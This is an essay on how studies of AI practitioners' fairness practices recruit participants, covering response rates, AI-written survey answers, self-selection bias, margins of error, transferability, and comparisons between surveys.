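Inviting people by name takes longer, but the researcher then knows how many refused. For Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, the subject was robustness, meaning whether a system still works acceptably when its inputs or surroundings change. They found about 1,200 candidates through GitHub, using searches such as "AI robustness", and 520 through LinkedIn. Of these 1,720 people, 143 answered:

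143 / 1,720 ≈ 8.3%

The researchers discarded 15 responses as inconsistent, random or meaningless, which left 128. The response rate of 8.3% is low, though Fenu and colleagues got only 6%, and publishing it helps readers judge how much the results could be affected by people who didn't respond. The researchers had also looked for people who already did this kind of work, so the candidates were not a cross-section of practitioners.

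Researchers can easily end up without a response rate. In a survey of software engineers, *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), the researchers sent the same link to professional mailing lists and to the paid panel Prolific. Afterwards they couldn't tell which respondents came from which source or calculate a response rate. A separate link for each source would at least have solved the first problem.

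### Paid panels and answers written by AI

*An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys* (2025) notes that paid panels such as Prolific let researchers reach practitioners outside their own networks. Respondents can also take part without their employer's permission or knowledge, which helps because companies don't want their staff to discuss fairness. But panels only reach people who sign up to answer surveys for money, and a senior engineer at a large AI company can probably earn more doing something else.

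Researchers must also trust what panel members say about themselves, which was a weakness of the surveys by Ferrara and by Voria. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, Litman, who studies online surveys, describes social networks where people trade tips on getting into surveys. Some sell their worker accounts for Amazon's Mechanical Turk, another site that pays people for small tasks. Many answers that looked automated came from people in other countries with poor English.

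AI makes the problem worse, because a respondent with no experience of machine learning can now produce a fluent paragraph about it. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a series of surveys with 250 people to measure how many used a language model to write their answers. The share ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk. Measures such as asking people not to use AI and disabling copy and paste reduced its use but didn't necessarily produce better data, since someone who has to type a careless answer may just type a shorter one.

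An AI agent could also complete a whole survey by itself. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built one that answered like a human and evaded the usual checks. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that Westwood overstates the danger and conflates several risks. They aren't neutral, since one of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but some evidence supports them. Xu and Malkin found no respondents using an agent that operates the browser by itself. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data* reports on another study, which found that chatbots were not yet infiltrating survey data. Two of the researchers on that study are also Prolific employees, though an outside expert on survey data called the work rigorous.

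The disagreement is mostly about how often this happens now. Westwood showed that it is possible. Agents are getting cheaper and better, so a reassuring result from early 2026 may not hold for a survey that opens next year.

Software that claims to detect AI-written text does not reliably catch AI-generated survey answers. *The Influence of Fraudulent AI-Generated Responses on Software Engineering Surveys* (2026) reports that, in a search for suspicious answers in four sets of survey data, automatic detectors had limits and researchers still needed to read answers by hand. In *Understanding LLM Usage Among Early-Career Software Engineers in Practice* (2026), a survey of Prolific members, a detection procedure flagged nobody, which may mean that every answer was genuine or that the procedure missed some. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes, because people pause and delete as they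 compose an answer, and pasted text doesn't show this.

Fairness surveys are particularly vulnerable to respondents who submit answers written by a language model. A generated answer about how a team handles bias will probably describe well-documented methods, such as rebalancing the data and comparing error rates between groups. If many respondents submit such answers, practitioners will seem to follow textbook methods more closely than they do. A genuine answer is more likely to include an odd detail, like the police model in Veale and colleagues' study that flagged only car washes.

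### Regions, groups and jobs that studies miss

Of the 161 studies in Deng and colleagues' review, 130 had participants from the United States, 62 from the United Kingdom or the rest of Europe, and only nine from Asia. Some studies had participants from several regions, so the numbers add up to more than 161.

Later in the review, they say that 38.42% of the studies recruited participants from the United States and 14.21% from the United Kingdom, which doesn't fit with 130 out of 161. The lower figures probably describe the countries of the studies' authors instead of their participants. They equal 73/190 and 27/190, and earlier in the review 73 studies have American authors and the share for British authors works out to 27. The total of 190 could come from counting a study once for each country its authors work in. The figure of 130 is therefore the better guide to where participants came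 from.

The shortage of studies in Asia matters because the few done there produced different answers. Deng and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison in which American practitioners worried that big data would reinforce racial and gender inequality, while Chinese practitioners were more optimistic and thought it could narrow income gaps between regions. Nine studies are too few to show how common either view is across a continent.

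Only 43% of the studies reported participants' gender and race. Many of these noted that white, male and Western practitioners were over-represented, but that depends on the comparison group. van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 men and five women for *Results-Actionability Gap* and say that this matches the usual gender balance in teams that build AI products. A sample can match the workforce and still differ greatly from the people the products affect.

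Matching the workforce may not be the best aim for a sample in a study of bias. Jakesch and colleagues' practitioner sample included only three or four Black respondents (2.2%), too few to say anything about Black practitioners as a group. Baltes and Ralph describe a remedy, quota sampling, in which a researcher recruits, say, ten people from each group even if one group makes up 90% of the staff. The sample's percentages then no longer match the workforce, but the researcher can compare the groups.

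In their review, Deng and colleagues also find that studies concentrate on machine-learning engineers, user-experience researchers and specialists in responsible AI. Lawyers, executives, compliance officers and the staff who buy AI systems appear less often, although any of them may decide whether a biased product goes on sale. Deng and colleagues call for research inside the companies that build the most advanced models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but acknowledge that access to practitioners remains a significant obstacle. Many people at ordinary technology companies refused Holstein and colleagues, so recruiting at the companies building the most advanced models won't be easy.

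### People who build on ready-made models

The population of practitioners is also changing. When Holstein and colleagues did their interviews, a team that sold an AI product had usually collected data and trained a model. Many teams now rent a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company has trained, and use it over the internet. Between February and May 2025, Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 people who mostly work this way, recruited through professional networks, LinkedIn, Bluesky and industry conferences. The group included four designers and two marketing professionals as well as software engineers and data scientists.

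Practitioners who write instructions for a model, connect it to their own documents and design what the user sees have a different job from most of Holstein's interviewees. They generally can't change the model's training data, so the most common remedy in Holstein's survey, collecting more training data, is mostly unavailable to them. Deng and colleagues found that most studies up to August 2025 dealt with older kinds of machine learning.

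Screening questions can make this gap worse. Asking whether people have machine-learning experience was reasonable when Ferrara and Voria studied how people train fair models. Today, the same question would exclude a marketing manager who has built a customer-service chatbot on a rented model, even though that manager decides how the chatbot treats customers.

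## Why purposive samples support transferability and not statistical generalisation

A researcher who interviews the marketing manager with the rented chatbot can learn how one team decides whether a product treats customers fairly, but not what share of teams decide that way. Statistical generalisation, which means inferring a population's figures from a sample, depends on random selection. Researchers usually choose practitioners to interview for their relevant experience, which makes the sample purposive. Such a sample can support transferability, the judgement that a finding from one setting probably applies in another because the two are alike in the ways that matter.

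### What a margin of error measures

Suppose that a company employs 20,000 AI practitioners and that exactly half of them think their team does too little about bias. A researcher draws 267 names by lottery, and all 267 people answer. The share who agree might come out at 47% or 54%, depending on whose names came up. If the researcher repeated the lottery many times, the results would cluster around 50%, and about 95 in every 100 would fall within this distance of it:

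1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the true share and n is the number of people in the sample. The square root is the standard deviation of the results, a measure of how widely they scatter, and 95% of a bell-shaped curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. For p = 0.5 and n = 267:

1.96 × √(0.25/267) ≈ 0.06

The margin of error is six percentage points. In practice the researcher doesn't know the true share, p, and uses the sample's share instead. A result of 50% suggests that the true share lies between 44% and 56%. The size of the company hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. Halving the margin of error requires a sample four times as large.

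The 267 respondents to Holstein and colleagues' survey were not randomly selected, so the usual margin of error of about six points does not apply to its percentages. The formula for that margin covers only the chance variation in random selection, not who saw the announcement or who ignored it. Even with random selection, six points would be too small for some of the percentages. The 73% who collected more data, for example, were 73% of only about 56 people, which gives a margin of 12 points.

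Random selection is rare in other fields too. In *Generalization in quantitative and qualitative research*, a paper for nursing researchers, Polit and Beck (2010) call it a myth that quantitative studies of people follow the random sampling model. Even when researchers do select participants at random, some of the people selected refuse to take part. Most researchers still use standard statistical tests that assume a random sample.

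### Why more answers don't cure self-selection

Suppose that 20% of practitioners care strongly about fairness, and an open call for a survey about it reaches 10,000 practitioners. If 4% of the 2,000 who care strongly answer, and 1% of the other 8,000 do, each group provides 80 responses. People who care strongly then make up half of the sample, although they are a fifth of the profession.

In general, if a share q of the profession cares strongly and those people are k times as likely to answer, their share of the sample is:

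kq / (kq + 1 − q)

With q = 0.2 and k = 4, this gives 0.8/1.6, or 50%. If they were only twice as likely to answer, it would be 33%, and if they were ten times as likely, 71%. The number of respondents doesn't appear in the formula, so a larger survey has the same bias. It does have a smaller margin of error, which makes the wrong answer look more precise:

| Respondents | Share who care strongly | Margin of error | Range the researcher would report | True share |
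|---|---|---|---|---|
| 267 | 50% | 6.0 points | 44% to 56% | 20% |
| 2,670 | 50% | 1.9 points | 48% to 52% | 20% |
| 26,700 | 50% | 0.6 points | 49.4% to 50.6% | 20% |

Polit and Beck recall that a large sample of *Literary Digest* readers led to the wrong prediction that Alfred Landon would defeat Franklin Roosevelt in the 1936 American presidential election. Baltes and Ralph similarly note that a researcher who wants to describe all software projects in Brazil, but has a list of only public-sector ones, will be wrong about the private sector however many projects the sample contains.

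Self-selection also distorts the answers to other questions. Suppose that 20% of practitioners care strongly about fairness, but they make up half of the respondents. If 60% of them test their models for bias and 10% of the others do, the true share for the profession is 20%, but the survey would find 35%. The survey would still get the difference between the two groups right. Baltes and Ralph therefore think that a broad but non-random sample can support a claim that two things go together, even when it can't support a percentage. But the comparison is right only if, within each group, people who test are as likely to respond as people who don't. Developers on teams that never test may well not respond, however much they care.

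### Describing a setting so that others can judge it

Transferability comes from education research. Guba (1981), in *Criteria for Assessing the Trustworthiness of Naturalistic Inquiries*, argued that behaviour depends so much on circumstances that researchers shouldn't look for laws that hold everywhere. They should offer "working hypotheses", which other people can apply in settings that are similar enough. Guba also cited Lee Cronbach's view that generalisations decay like radioactive substances, until each is "more history than science". Some of what practitioners said about fairness before teams began renting their models is probably out of date.

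Guba and Yvonna Lincoln developed the idea of transferability in their 1985 book *Naturalistic Inquiry*. In *Criteria for Assessing Naturalistic Inquiries as Reports*, Lincoln and Guba (1988) restated that a finding can transfer from setting A to setting B if B is sufficiently like A in the respects that mattered in A. Those respects differ from study to study.

The researcher's job is to describe the setting they studied, and the reader, who knows their own setting, decides whether the two are similar enough for the findings to apply. The researcher can't decide this in advance because the reader might work at a bank, a hospital or a games company.

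To support transferability, the researcher has to provide what the anthropologist Clifford Geertz called thick description. Lincoln and Guba say that such a description has to make clear what events mean to the people involved, and that length alone isn't enough. "The team checks for bias before each release" is thin. A thick version might add that the data scientist runs the check alone, that the product manager can waive it when a release is late, and that colleagues treat it as a formality because no result has ever held back a launch. A reader whose company has the same written rule, but whose manager does hold back launches, would see that the settings differ.

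Purposive sampling supports transferability because it can bring out variety. Guba's example is to ask each participant to name someone whose views differ as much as possible from their own. Unlike ordinary snowball sampling, this could lead from an engineer who champions fairness to a colleague who thinks fairness checks are a waste of time and might not have answered an open call.

Even when two settings match well, Guba advised testing the finding in the new one to be safe.

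### Generalising to a theory

Researchers can also generalise from a few cases to an explanation. Polit and Beck, following Firestone's 1993 scheme, call this analytic generalisation and distinguish it from statistical generalisation and transfer. Baltes and Ralph cite Yin, who writes about case studies, for the view that qualitative researchers generalise this way and don't sample a population.

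Deng, Yildirim and colleagues described "piggybacking", such as adding fairness questions to a compulsory privacy assessment. To transfer this finding to their own company, a reader would check whether it has such an assessment. A researcher building a theory might instead propose that fairness work continues under deadline pressure when it is part of a check that can already stop a launch. That explanation could also apply to a security review at a bank that doesn't use the privacy assessment.

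Support for a theory depends on whether it holds in cases where it could fail, not on what share of companies piggyback. One such case would be a company where managers added fairness to a compulsory check and employees then ticked the box without looking. Polit and Beck recommend seeking out unusual cases like this because they show where an explanation stops working. They also cite two other nursing scholars who warn researchers against stopping "at the 'aha'", when the first neat explanation occurs to them. The same warning applies to Mishra and Khazanchi's match between their six themes and procedural justice.

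### One finding, judged from two other settings

Suppose a German company with 30 employees sells mathematics tutoring software to schools, and its head of product reads Holstein and colleagues' finding that companies selling software to American schools often lacked the demographic data to check their products for bias.

| Feature | Teams in the interviews | German company |
|---|---|---|
| Sector | School software, among other products | School software |
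| Law | District policies and a federal privacy law typically stop companies from collecting pupils' demographic data | European data-protection law restricts data on ethnicity more tightly than data on gender |
| Company size | Major companies, which the researchers don't name | 30 people |
| Access to demographic data | None on individual pupils | None on ethnicity, but perhaps gender, if the schools agree |

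Parts of the finding transfer better than others. The lack of individual data probably carries over for ethnicity but may not for gender, so the head of product shouldn't cite the study as a reason not to ask the schools. Some teams tried figures for whole regions but gave up for lack of time and staff, which is even more likely in a company of 30. The remark that perhaps only a school's gifted pupils use a product transfers best, because it doesn't depend on the law or the size of the company. It applies wherever only some of a school's pupils use the product. It has the least numerical support, though, since it came from one person.

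An American hospital that builds its own diagnostic model is in the same country as the school-software companies, but the finding applies poorly to it because hospitals usually record patients' sex and often their race. The medical developers in Fantus and colleagues' focus groups complained instead that too few of the patients in their data were Black or Asian. Polit and Beck describe a way of ranking settings from most to least similar, which they credit to the methodologist Donald Campbell. Here the ranking should depend mainly on why the data are missing, and very little on whether the settings are in the same country.

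### Whether transferability excuses weak sampling

The label "purposive" is broad, and a researcher could apply it to a sample of whoever was available without explaining further. Baltes and Ralph classed 149 of the 204 sampling steps they examined as purposive, counting any step in which the researchers had applied a filter, such as a project's popularity.

Smith (2017), writing for sport and exercise researchers in *Generalizability in qualitative research*, defends small, deliberately chosen samples. These researchers want a rich understanding of people's lives, not estimates of percentages, so Smith objects when they apologise for a lack of statistical generalisability as if they had tried for it and failed. Baltes and Ralph partly agree, and call it prejudice to disparage a qualitative study for having "a sample of 1". But they would still ask why the researcher chose that site and how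 far the conclusions seem to transfer. Guba likewise expected researchers to show that their choice of participants had widened the range of information.

Smith is right about percentages, but a poor sample also damages transferability. If every interviewee champions fairness, a reader on an indifferent team will find nobody in a similar position. The researcher also has no contrasting case to help identify which features of the setting produced the finding.

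Another complaint is that transferability leaves readers with the hardest task, judging whether the findings apply elsewhere, when they have only the details the researcher chose to publish. Polit and Beck's own figures support this. In over 1,000 articles that eight leading nursing journals published in 2005 and 2006, nearly 20% didn't report the participants' sex, two-thirds didn't report race or ethnicity, and nearly half didn't report average age. The qualitative articles left out these details more often than the quantitative ones. Researchers who omit such basic facts are unlikely to have described the setting in any depth.

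Lincoln and Guba's defence, that a researcher can't know every reader's circumstances, is fair but incomplete. Polit and Beck reply that researchers can still say which features of their own setting seem to matter. For the school software, a sentence such as "we think this depends on who holds the pupils' records" would have saved the German reader a lot of guesswork.

Smith relies on readers even more, holding that a finding transfers when readers believe it overlaps with their own situation or feel they can apply it. This standard seems too easy to meet. A manager who already thinks bias is purely a data problem will see their own company in any study that agrees, whether or not the two settings are alike.

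### Whether a careful non-random survey can still estimate

Researchers who run large surveys can't rely on transferability as easily, because they usually want numerical results. Baltes and Ralph say that a survey meant to generalise needs a defensible argument that its sample resembles the population, and that random selection is only one way to support that argument.

They give the example of a list of 10,000 software projects, 70% of them open source. One researcher draws ten at random and gets four open-source projects. A random draw of ten would include four or fewer about one time in twenty. Another researcher deliberately picks 14 open-source projects and six closed ones, which matches the list exactly. The deliberate sample is more representative, but only in the respect the researcher thought of. A large random sample also tends to match the list in respects nobody thought of.

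Polit and Beck consider quotas far better than taking whoever is convenient, because researchers can fill them until the sample has the right mix of, say, men and women. Researchers can also correct the mix afterwards by weighting. In the self-selection example, people who care strongly are 50% of the sample and should be 20%, so each of their answers would count as 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and each answer from the others as 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. The estimated share of practitioners who test for bias then falls from 35% to the true 20%. Weighting reduces precision, so the 267 weighted answers give an estimate about as precise as 196 unweighted ones would.

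Weighting works in the example only because we made up the population and know that 20% of it cares strongly. A real researcher would be running the survey partly to learn that figure. Weighting by something easier to measure, such as gender, removes the bias only to the extent that gender explains who answers and what they say. Even for gender, there is no census of AI practitioners to supply the correct proportions.

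A researcher could at least show how much the result depends on who chose to answer. When half of the respondents care strongly about fairness, the true share is 50% if people who care strongly are as likely to answer as others, 33% if they are twice as likely, and 20% if they are four times as likely. A range of 20% to 50% is less impressive than 50% plus or minus six points, but much easier to defend.

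Baltes and Ralph recommend that researchers recruit through more than one channel and compare the answers, send reminders, publish the response rate, and compare early respondents with late ones, who may resemble the people who never answered. They would reject a survey of 3D animators at big game companies if the researchers had only posted on mailing lists and tried none of these steps. But they think it capricious to reject a survey merely for lacking a random sample, since almost none of the surveys that journals accept have one.

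These checks can reveal bias but can't rule it out, since every channel may attract the same sort of person. Baltes and Ralph argue that if only 1% of 10,000 developers from 100 countries said they had abandoned a way of working because of low morale, the true figure might not be 1% but would probably still be low. This reasoning is riskier for surveys about fairness. If few respondents say that their team ignores bias, it may be because people on such teams didn't open the survey.

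### A varied sample offered as a cure

Boufaied and two co-authors sensibly left fairness out of the recruitment messages for their 26 interviews and asked instead for experience with AI projects. They didn't want to attract only people who already cared about fairness. This seems to have had some effect, since one participant said it was the "first time" they had heard of fairness.

The paper also describes many of its limits. Volunteers may still have been keener on fairness than other practitioners, and may have exaggerated their efforts because fairness is socially desirable. No participant was willing to check the researchers' interpretation after the interview. Most participants worked in teams of 4 to 12 people, and the researchers didn't collect company size systematically. They warn that practices may differ in large companies with a dedicated responsible-AI team or an ethics board.

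The passage on statistical generalisation is less convincing. The researchers say that they don't intend it "due to the limited sample size", and that "to mitigate this" they interviewed people from different organisations, fields, countries, genders and levels of experience. But the main obstacle is how participants were recruited, not how many there were. Even with 2,600 volunteers from the same sources, the researchers couldn't have given a valid margin of error. Interviewing a varied group improves the chance of hearing about different problems, but the proportions still describe only the people who happened to take part.

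The reported figure of 23 countries also overstates the sample's variety. The participant table lists projects in only 22, because Luxembourg appears in the key but not beside any participant. Twelve of those 22 countries have only one participant each. One consultant had worked on projects in four countries, and the only participant with a project in Norway also had one in South Korea.

Even so, the paper makes a claim about the whole industry. The researchers found no meaningful differences between roles, levels of seniority or regions in who raised each theme, and they take this to suggest that the immaturity of fairness practices is "structural and industry-wide". With so few people, they could easily have missed a real difference. Six participants had two years' experience or less, and six had at least six years. Suppose that, across the profession, two-thirds of such juniors leave fairness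 out of their decisions but only one-third of the experienced people do. In 37% of random samples of six from each group, the juniors who leave it out would outnumber the experienced people who do by one at most, or not at all, and few researchers would call that a meaningful difference.

Some of the counts are also inconsistent. In the discussion, a majority had no techniques for promoting fairness, but in the results the number is 11 of 26. One table lists 11 participants who used ordinary performance measures such as accuracy as a stand-in for fairness, and another lists 16. For guidance on sampling, the paper cites Baltes and Ralph, who recommend against admitting bias in the limitations section and then presenting the results as nearly universal in the conclusion.

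In the interviews, people working on telecommunications in Ecuador, computer vision in Canada, and web and mobile applications in Pakistan all said that fairness played no part when their teams traded off performance, usability and deadlines. So the problem isn't confined to one sector or one country's law. Similar results under different conditions make a finding more robust, as Polit and Beck point out, but they don't show how common it is.

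### What a study has to report

Guba wanted researchers to publish a full description of the setting, in an appendix if necessary. Polit and Beck ask at least for the place, the dates and the participants' basic characteristics, and Baltes and Ralph for an account of every step in the sampling. For a study of how developers handle bias, a reader would need to know:

- the sector, the product and the people it affects
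- which country's law applies, and what it stops the team from doing with demographic data
- the size of the company and the team, and whether anyone there works on fairness full time
- whether the team trained its model or rents one
- who can delay a release
- whom the researchers wanted to learn about, how they looked for participants, and how many people refused
- what the invitation said about fairness, and what definition participants received, if any
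- when the fieldwork took place

The first few items conflict with confidentiality. Polit and Beck think that researchers hide locations too readily, and that naming Boston instead of "a large American city" would seldom expose anyone. That may be true of a study of nurses, but "a tutoring product from a large company in Seattle" could identify a single team, and many of the people Holstein and colleagues approached refused because they feared this kind of exposure. Researchers can give ranges, such as 10 to 49 employees, and keep the table of companies separate from the quotations so that readers can't match them. Readers then lose some detail about each speaker but can still see what kinds of setting the study covers.

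The date of the fieldwork is much easier to report, because it reveals almost nothing confidential. Yet Mishra and Khazanchi omit it, so a manager can't easily tell whether their six themes still apply to a team that uses a vendor's model.

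## Whether findings from one sample hold in another

The most direct way to check whether a finding still holds, or ever applied beyond the original sample, is to ask other people the same questions. Researchers who study AI practitioners rarely do this, but Oldfield (2023), in *Technical challenges and perception*, gave Holstein and colleagues' questionnaire to a new group of practitioners to see what had improved since 2019.

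### The same questionnaire, answered by 21 people

Oldfield announced the survey to about 2,000 people on social media, posted it in LinkedIn and Slack groups, shared the link in conference chats and approached more than 100 people directly. Twenty-one people answered, or about 1%, and most were white men. The paper doesn't say when the survey ran, but the journal received the manuscript in September 2022, so the answers come from 2022 at the latest.

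Oldfield compared the raw percentages with Holstein's and ran no statistical tests. The paper doesn't give the number of people behind each percentage, but the figures fit 20 people on most questions and 19 on some. The last column below is based on those counts.

| Answer | Holstein and colleagues | Oldfield | People in Oldfield's sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team gives fairness high priority | 21% | 45% | 9 of 20 |
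| Team gives fairness no priority | 36% | 10% | 2 of 20 |
| Team has some control over data collection | 65% | 68.4% | 13 of 19 |
| Tools to help developers and data collectors communicate would be very useful or better | 52% of those asked | 60% | 12 of 20 |

The size of the rise from 21% to 45% is uncertain because the 45% comes from only 20 people. The usual margin-of-error formula is unreliable for a sample this small, but a standard correction gives a range of roughly 26% to 66%, generously assuming that Oldfield drew the 20 at random. The true share could be slightly above Holstein's 21% or three times as high.

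Chance alone is not a good explanation for the rise from 21% in Holstein's sample to 45% in Oldfield's. If the true share had stayed at 21%, a random sample of 20 would include nine or more people whose teams prioritised fairness only about one time in 70. Differences in who volunteered are a bigger problem. Even if nothing in the industry had changed, the share would have risen to 45% if people whose teams prioritised fairness were about three times as likely as others to answer Oldfield's call. Holstein's sample had volunteers too, so Oldfield's would need to be more skewed than Holstein's by that factor. This is quite possible, since 99% of the people who saw Oldfield's announcement ignored it.

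The two samples also differed in company size and sector. Half of Oldfield's respondents worked at firms with fewer than 250 employees, while many of Holstein's worked at very large ones. If anything, that should have lowered the figure, since Deng and colleagues report that startups find it harder than large companies to get support for fairness work. But Oldfield's respondents most often worked in healthcare and financial services, where laws regulate how companies treat people. One wrote that credit scoring was a core part of the business and "fundamentally about fairness". In a sample of 20, a few more people like that would change the result considerably.

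Oldfield's own sample offers slightly better evidence of change. Asked when they had started to prioritise fairness, 40% of respondents said they had only just begun, 10% said within the last six months, and only 15% said more than five years earlier. These answers don't require a comparison with Holstein, but they rely on people's memories, and companies less than five years old could not have started that early.

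Several of the other comparisons don't work. Oldfield reports that 50% of respondents considered fairness when collecting data, down from 58% in Holstein's 2019 survey. But Holstein's 58% covered only people whose teams had some control over data. Oldfield had 13 such respondents, and 50% of 13 isn't a whole number, so the 50% probably covers the whole sample. Holstein's comparable figure is 38%, which makes the change an increase.

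In Holstein's survey, 71% of respondents wanted tools for predicting the side effects of a fix, but only 11.2% did in Oldfield's. Oldfield suggests that someone may have built such tools between the two surveys, or that practitioners had moved on to other concerns. A mistake in the 11.2% figure seems more likely, because no whole number of respondents out of 21 or fewer gives that percentage.

More of Oldfield's respondents than Holstein's had found fairness issues in their products, and Oldfield takes this as a sign of little progress. It could equally be a sign of progress, since teams that test more will find more issues.

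Some practitioners refused to answer, telling Oldfield that their companies might not like it. According to Oldfield, 17 of them were willing to fill in Oldfield's other survey, on how people perceive AI, which used branching to ask practitioners several of the same questions. Changing the title was apparently enough to bring them in, but both surveys were anonymous, so it isn't clear how anyone could tell that these were the same people.

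The second survey had 101 respondents, and Oldfield justifies analysing it by saying that more than 20 is "a statistically valid sample". There is no such threshold, because the number needed depends on how precise the answer has to be. Oldfield does say that the results from the 21 practitioners "are not generally applicable" and offer only limited insight.

### How the result travelled

Later readers are less likely to see that warning. Deng and colleagues cite the survey as quantitative evidence that practitioners' awareness is growing. They mention that its sampling and design differed from Holstein's, but not that 21 people answered it.

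They also date the survey to 2024 and credit it to "Oldfield et al.", which makes it sound like a newer and larger project. Their reference list shows they mean the same paper, which Oldfield wrote alone. The journal accepted it in June 2023 and later included it in a 2024 issue.

Deng and colleagues report that studies published between 2019 and 2022 often found developers who had never thought of fairness as relevant to their work, and that more recent studies find developers much more aware of it. Oldfield's survey supports this change if it is dated by publication, but its fieldwork belongs to the earlier period.

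Oldfield wrote that the higher figure "could indicate" a general move towards prioritising fairness, but immediately warned that the main reasons were to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity. Deng and colleagues quote the remark about a general move but leave out the warning and Oldfield's conclusion that, overall, "very little has changed" since 2019.

But Oldfield's warning also has a problem. Respondents' most common reason for prioritising fairness was to improve their products (95%), followed by legal requirements (68.4%), a sense of ethical responsibility (60%) and the wish to avoid a PR disaster (57.9%). Respondents may have chosen the reasons that made them look best, but the survey can't show that.

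Oldfield's 21 answers add very little support for the trend, but Deng and colleagues may still be right about it. They cite many other studies, including a 2024 survey by Bughin of more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe.

### Going back to the same people

Researchers can measure change better by questioning the same people twice than by questioning two separate groups. Suppose that 6 of 26 practitioners say in 2020 that their team takes fairness seriously, and 12 of 26 say so in 2023. If these are separate groups, the number may have risen because the second group includes more people from banks. If they are the same 26 people, the researcher can see, for example, that seven changed their answer to yes and one changed to no, and can ask the seven what happened.

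Vaast (2025), in *Experiencing and Addressing the Moral Ambivalence of Developing Digital Technology*, came close to testing this, with 55 interviews of AI developers in 2020 and 43 in 2023. According to Deng and colleagues, the later round returned to the same 26 practitioners as the earlier one. Both accounts can be right if people gave more than one interview each, or if 26 people took part in both rounds and others in only one. Deng and colleagues report that interviewees, whatever their experience with AI ethics work, saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important.

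This design rules out the main objection to Oldfield's comparison, because a different mix of companies or sectors can't explain a change among the same people, except where someone changed jobs. But everybody is three years older, and someone who was junior in 2020 may hear more about ethics in 2023 only because they now attend the meetings where managers discuss it. A long first interview might also make people notice the moral side of their work more afterwards. And researchers can only re-interview people who still answer their emails, who may be the ones who enjoyed the subject.

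Vaast also studied a different subject, moral ambivalence. Developers often see reasonable arguments for opposite courses of action, and the study is about how they cope with this. It can support the claim that ethics became a more prominent topic at work between 2020 and 2023, but it can't confirm that the share of teams giving fairness high priority doubled, or even that fairness was the part of ethics people had in mind.

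Deng and colleagues cite four more interview studies, from 2024 and 2025, in which practitioners said they were more aware of concepts such as fairness than when they began working on AI. Most people would say the same about most parts of their job. To separate changes in the industry from the effects of experience, researchers would need to interview the original group again and also recruit newcomers, then check whether juniors in 2023 answer differently from juniors in 2020.

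### Four rankings that disagree about fairness

Another test is to compare the four ranking surveys in Deng and colleagues' review. By their account, privacy ranked first in all four, but fairness ranked differently across them.

| Survey | Where fairness ranked | How the survey differed |
|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues, 2022 | Among the higher priorities | American practitioners, most of whom answered a call on Twitter |
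| Khan and colleagues, 2023 | Among the higher priorities | Lawmakers as well as practitioners |
| Pant and colleagues, 2024 | Below concerns such as safety and reliability | Studied practitioners' awareness of ethics and the challenges they face |
| Olson and colleagues, 2025 | Below concerns such as safety and reliability | Software development, with a focus on how demographics shape who speaks up about ethics |

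Fairness ranked high in the two earlier surveys and low in the two later ones, but four surveys can't establish a trend. If two high and two low results fell in a random order, the two high ones would come first one time in six. A real decline would also be hard to reconcile with the rise Oldfield reported. Rankings show only relative importance, so practitioners might care more about fairness than they used to and still rank it lower because their concern about safety has grown even more.

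The wording and form of the questions are a more promising explanation, as the survey by Jakesch and colleagues shows. It measured the same people's priorities in three ways. Respondents picked the five most important values for AI systems from a list of 12. They rated how important individual values were in a particular situation, such as a bank using AI to reject loan applications. They also chose between two conflicting values, for example when treating people equally would require collecting more sensitive data.

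Whether fairness appears to be a high priority for the 140 practitioners in the analysis depends on the task used to measure it. They picked fairness among their top five more often than the general public did. When they rated its importance in a particular situation, they rated it slightly lower than the public did, after adjusting for background. When fairness conflicted with privacy, most respondents in every group chose privacy.

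Preferences also depended on the situation. Across all groups combined, respondents preferred fairness to performance for the bank and for a company choosing advertisements, but preferred performance for a medical clinic predicting disease and for a film-streaming service. This lends some support to a shaky result from Ferrara and colleagues, whose 14 respondents in medicine and science rated fairness well below most other qualities. Jakesch and colleagues had far more answers about medicine, although most came from members of the public and crowdworkers. Respondents will probably rank fairness lower in a survey where most have hospitals in mind than in one where most think of loans.

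Jakesch and colleagues also told respondents what each value meant. They defined a fair system as one that "treats all people equally" and doesn't reinforce stereotypes. Someone who thinks fairness sometimes requires treating people differently, such as by adjusting a test score for a disadvantaged group, might rate this definition lower than their own.

Sampling probably explains part of the disagreement as well. In the survey by Jakesch and colleagues, liberal-leaning respondents were 15.5% more likely to put fairness ahead of performance, and half of the practitioners leaned liberal. A survey that recruited through employers instead of Twitter might reach fewer liberals and find a lower rank for fairness. Deng and colleagues think differences in context and sampling likely explain the split, and all four papers list this limitation.

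The agreement about privacy is more impressive than the disagreement about fairness is worrying, but it is less clear than it looks. Jakesch and colleagues report that practitioners rated privacy as less important than the public did, and do not report that practitioners put it first. Privacy ranked ahead of fairness and performance mainly in the choices between conflicting values.

Deng and colleagues attribute the emphasis on privacy to regulation, which seems right. The European data-protection law covers nearly every company that handles personal data in Europe, so practitioners in very different jobs have the same reason to worry about privacy. Discrimination laws have the most effect in fields such as lending and hiring. If regulation explains the rankings, privacy should rank high nearly everywhere and fairness should vary by sector, which is roughly the pattern in the four surveys.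 Nobody seems to have tested this by giving the same questionnaire to enough people in each of several sectors.

### What recurs and what has changed

Researchers rarely repeat a survey, so most of the evidence that findings hold in other samples comes from separate studies that reached the same conclusion. Deng and colleagues read all 161 studies in their review with this in mind.

The most common complaint is that companies don't support the work. More than 120 of the studies, or at least three in four, mention that responsible AI gets less priority than other AI development. Practitioners describe teams with too few people, product schedules that leave time only for a superficial check, and colleagues who choose other work because it comes with more resources. Holstein and colleagues heard a similar complaint in 2019, when most interviewees said their employers didn't generally reward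 them for working on fairness. Studies from 2025 still report this lack of support.

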